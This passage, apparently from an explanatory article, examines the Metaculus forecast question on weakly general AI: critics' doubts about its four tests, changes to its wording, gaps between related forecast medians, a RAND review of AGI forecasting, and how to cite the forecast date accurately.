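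Some critics go further and say that a pass wouldn't be evidence of general ability at all, because three of the tests are narrow, harmless tasks and training a model on particular tasks is much easier than building a generally capable machine. One critic imagined a developer who trains a language model further on pronoun puzzles and Montezuma's Revenge. The result would be a single network that could do all the tasks and explain itself, so it would count as unified. A defender replied that the tests were chosen to be so different because a single system that passed all four would be able to do many other things.

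The defender is probably right about the systems that are close to passing, because Astra and its competitors are general-purpose models. But the critic is right about the wording, because Aguirre excluded a collection of specialised sub-systems, and one network with extra training on four tasks isn't clearly such a collection. If the first system to qualify comes from a company that trained it for the four tests, its pass will be little evidence of what else it can do.

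The tests are all short, so a system could also pass them and still be unable to replace an office worker whose projects last for weeks. Conversely, a system could do most office work and still fail the Turing test. Weakly general AI could therefore arrive years before or after the changes that most readers care about.

The defence of the question is that precise tests make a forecast checkable. When one forum user dismissed the question, another asked what a better criterion would be. The answer was the ability to do AI research as well as the best people at the leading companies. But the user who proposed this acknowledged that if such a system is dangerous, it may be too late to do anything about it by the time the question resolves. An earlier, more limited test gives less information, but people can still act on it.

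The Manifold market had no precise tests, and one trader refused to bet because the result depended on industry experts, whom they considered biased. This trader wanted a test that a system either passes or fails. Another replied that the Turing test isn't well defined either, and that chatbots had already beaten some versions of it. Naming a test therefore doesn't make it precise, as the Loebner silver medal also shows.

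Precision also requires the question's wording to stay the same. One forum participant said they would be very upset if they had forecast a late date and lost because Metaculus changed the SAT rule. When Metaculus later dropped the rule, the forecasters who had read the criteria most carefully lost out.

It is unclear how many forecasters read the criteria. Some think Metaculus users usually check how a question's definition differs from its headline, while others think many users forecast their own idea of AGI. Commenters on Leong's post found a possible sign that many do the latter. A superintelligent AI should be able to do whatever a general AI can, so it shouldn't arrive sooner. But in October 2026, the median date for general AI was 38 months after the one for weakly general AI, while the median forecast for the time from weak AGI to superintelligence was only 28.1 months. In October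 2025, the figures were 68 and 32.8 months.

The gap has some innocent explanations. Only 357 people had answered the question about superintelligence, and the difference between two medians isn't always the median of the differences. A superintelligent program without a robot body also couldn't assemble the model car that the general AI question requires. Still, the 2025 gap is too large to explain easily unless some users were answering the headline rather than the criteria. The criticism and the defence are therefore both partly right, because the criteria are precise enough to check but the forecast may be partly about something other than those criteria.

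### What the date can be cited for

AGI forecasts depend heavily on the definition used. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, cite a large survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. These dates are 69 years apart, though either target might be called AGI. Different wordings of the same definition moved the answer by another ten to fifteen years.

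Even this review confuses Metaculus's two questions. It reports that estimates based on the criteria for "weak" and "strong" AGI fell from 50 years away to five. In the known record, however, the forecast for the weakly general system was never more than about 30 years away, and it was about two years away throughout 2025. Language models wrote most of the review's text and researchers checked it, which may explain the error.

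Sarma and colleagues also point out that the field has hardly any resolved forecasts to check its methods against. One critic on a forum considered the Metaculus dates no better than chance. Another user objected that this depends on what chance means, since spreading the probability evenly over all future years would obviously be worse. The objection is fair, but doing better than an even spread is a very low bar. The question itself offers little evidence so far about the forecasters' accuracy. The median forecast in 2023 was 18 October 2025, and that date passed without a resolution, as half of all such medians should if forecasters are well calibrated. A system from before that date could still turn out to qualify.

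Because of these gaps, Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to decide which futures to prepare for instead of planning around a single date. For Metaculus's question, this means looking at both quartiles. An organisation that would be in trouble if weakly general AI arrived in 2027 should keep preparing for that possibility even though the median has moved to 2028.

The date is good evidence of what a large group of interested people believed about the four tests at a particular time. It can show that their expected date moved much earlier between April 2022 and spring 2023, and again in autumn 2026. It can't show that AI progress slowed in 2025, because the median would have moved later even without a slowdown. It isn't a forecast of human-level AI, job losses or a catastrophe, and it isn't a survey of experts, since anyone can join the site.

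As Leong noted, the predicted date also isn't when such a system will first exist, because a company may keep a model private for months. An accurate citation gives the day of the forecast, the range and the event. For example, on 26 October 2026 the forecast by about 1,800 Metaculus users gave a 50% chance that a single system Metaculus would accept as passing the four tests would be publicly announced by 3 September 2027. The middle half of the probability ran from September 2026 to November 2029.
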